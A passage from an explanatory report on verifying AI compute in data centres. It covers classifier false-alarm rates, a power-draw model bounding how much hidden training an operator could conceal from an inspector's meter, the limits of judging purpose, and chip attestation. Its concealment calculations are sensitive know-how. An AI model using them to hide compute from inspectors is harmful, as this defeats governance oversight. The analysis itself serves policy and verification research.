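Small error rates can produce many false alarms in a large data centre. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook about 3% of other work for training, so it would wrongly flag around 300 of 10,000 chips doing permitted work. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, a rate that would produce more than 1,100 alarms an hour across 10,000 chips. His test of permitted inference produced no alarms but lasted only 28 minutes, so the true rate could be as high as six an hour for each chip.

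Frontier training needs many chips at once, so an inspector could ignore scattered alarms and look for large groups of chips that raise alarms together. This would help filter out random errors. But if the operator ran an unusual, permitted job on a thousand chips, they might all raise the same false alarm.

#### How much hidden work fits under a power reading

Some rules depend on the number of operations, and a power meter is a poor way to count them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, divide the energy a data centre uses into three parts:

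E = r_d × D + r_h × H + E₀

D is the number of declared operations and H the number of hidden ones. The energy that each kind of operation takes is r_d or r_h, and E₀ covers cooling and other overheads. The inspector measures only E. The operator can change the energy per operation by using shorter numbers or a different clock speed, so a cheat can do the declared work cheaply and spend the savings on hidden work. Leaving out overheads, the most a cheat can hide is

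H = (highest r_d − lowest r_d) × D / lowest r_h

If a declared operation takes between 2 and 3 units of energy and a hidden one takes 1, then 50 declared operations can conceal 50 hidden ones, provided the chip has time for both.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated that, on Nvidia A100 chips, an inspector using the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to up to 116% of the chip's full capacity at the declared settings. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use shorter numbers, which the chip handles faster. This is a worst case, but a schedule that matched the energy of honest work did hide at least 41%. The upper limit falls to about 6% if the inspector can rerun the declared work and the operator accepts several other restrictions, but this requires more of the access that operators want to avoid giving.

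#### What the classification leaves open

These methods identify an activity, but most rules on AI chips and models concern its purpose. The American rule of November 2026 exempts recommender systems but not chatbots. The classifiers would label the training of either one simply as training, because they sort work only into broad classes. The purpose of inference is no easier to judge, because processing civilian and military documents requires the same kinds of calculation.

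Classification is more useful for checking a narrow promise, for example that a data centre only runs finished models or trains nothing above an agreed size. It would still miss some gains in capability. Daley notes that developers can now improve a model's results without a new training run by letting it reason for longer.

Learning more would take the detailed proofs that O'Gara and colleagues describe. A chip with a protected area could run a program in secret and sign a statement identifying the program. An inspector who had approved that program beforehand could then confirm that it had run, without seeing the customer's data. The signature would be only as reliable as the chip's resistance to tampering, and according to Kimpson and colleagues, chips with the tamper-resistant monitoring this would require do not yet exist. Tampering also limits Rahman and Tajdari's method, since an operator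 who controls the software could replay old readings. The probes avoid that weakness because the inspector owns them, but someone has to install and guard them.
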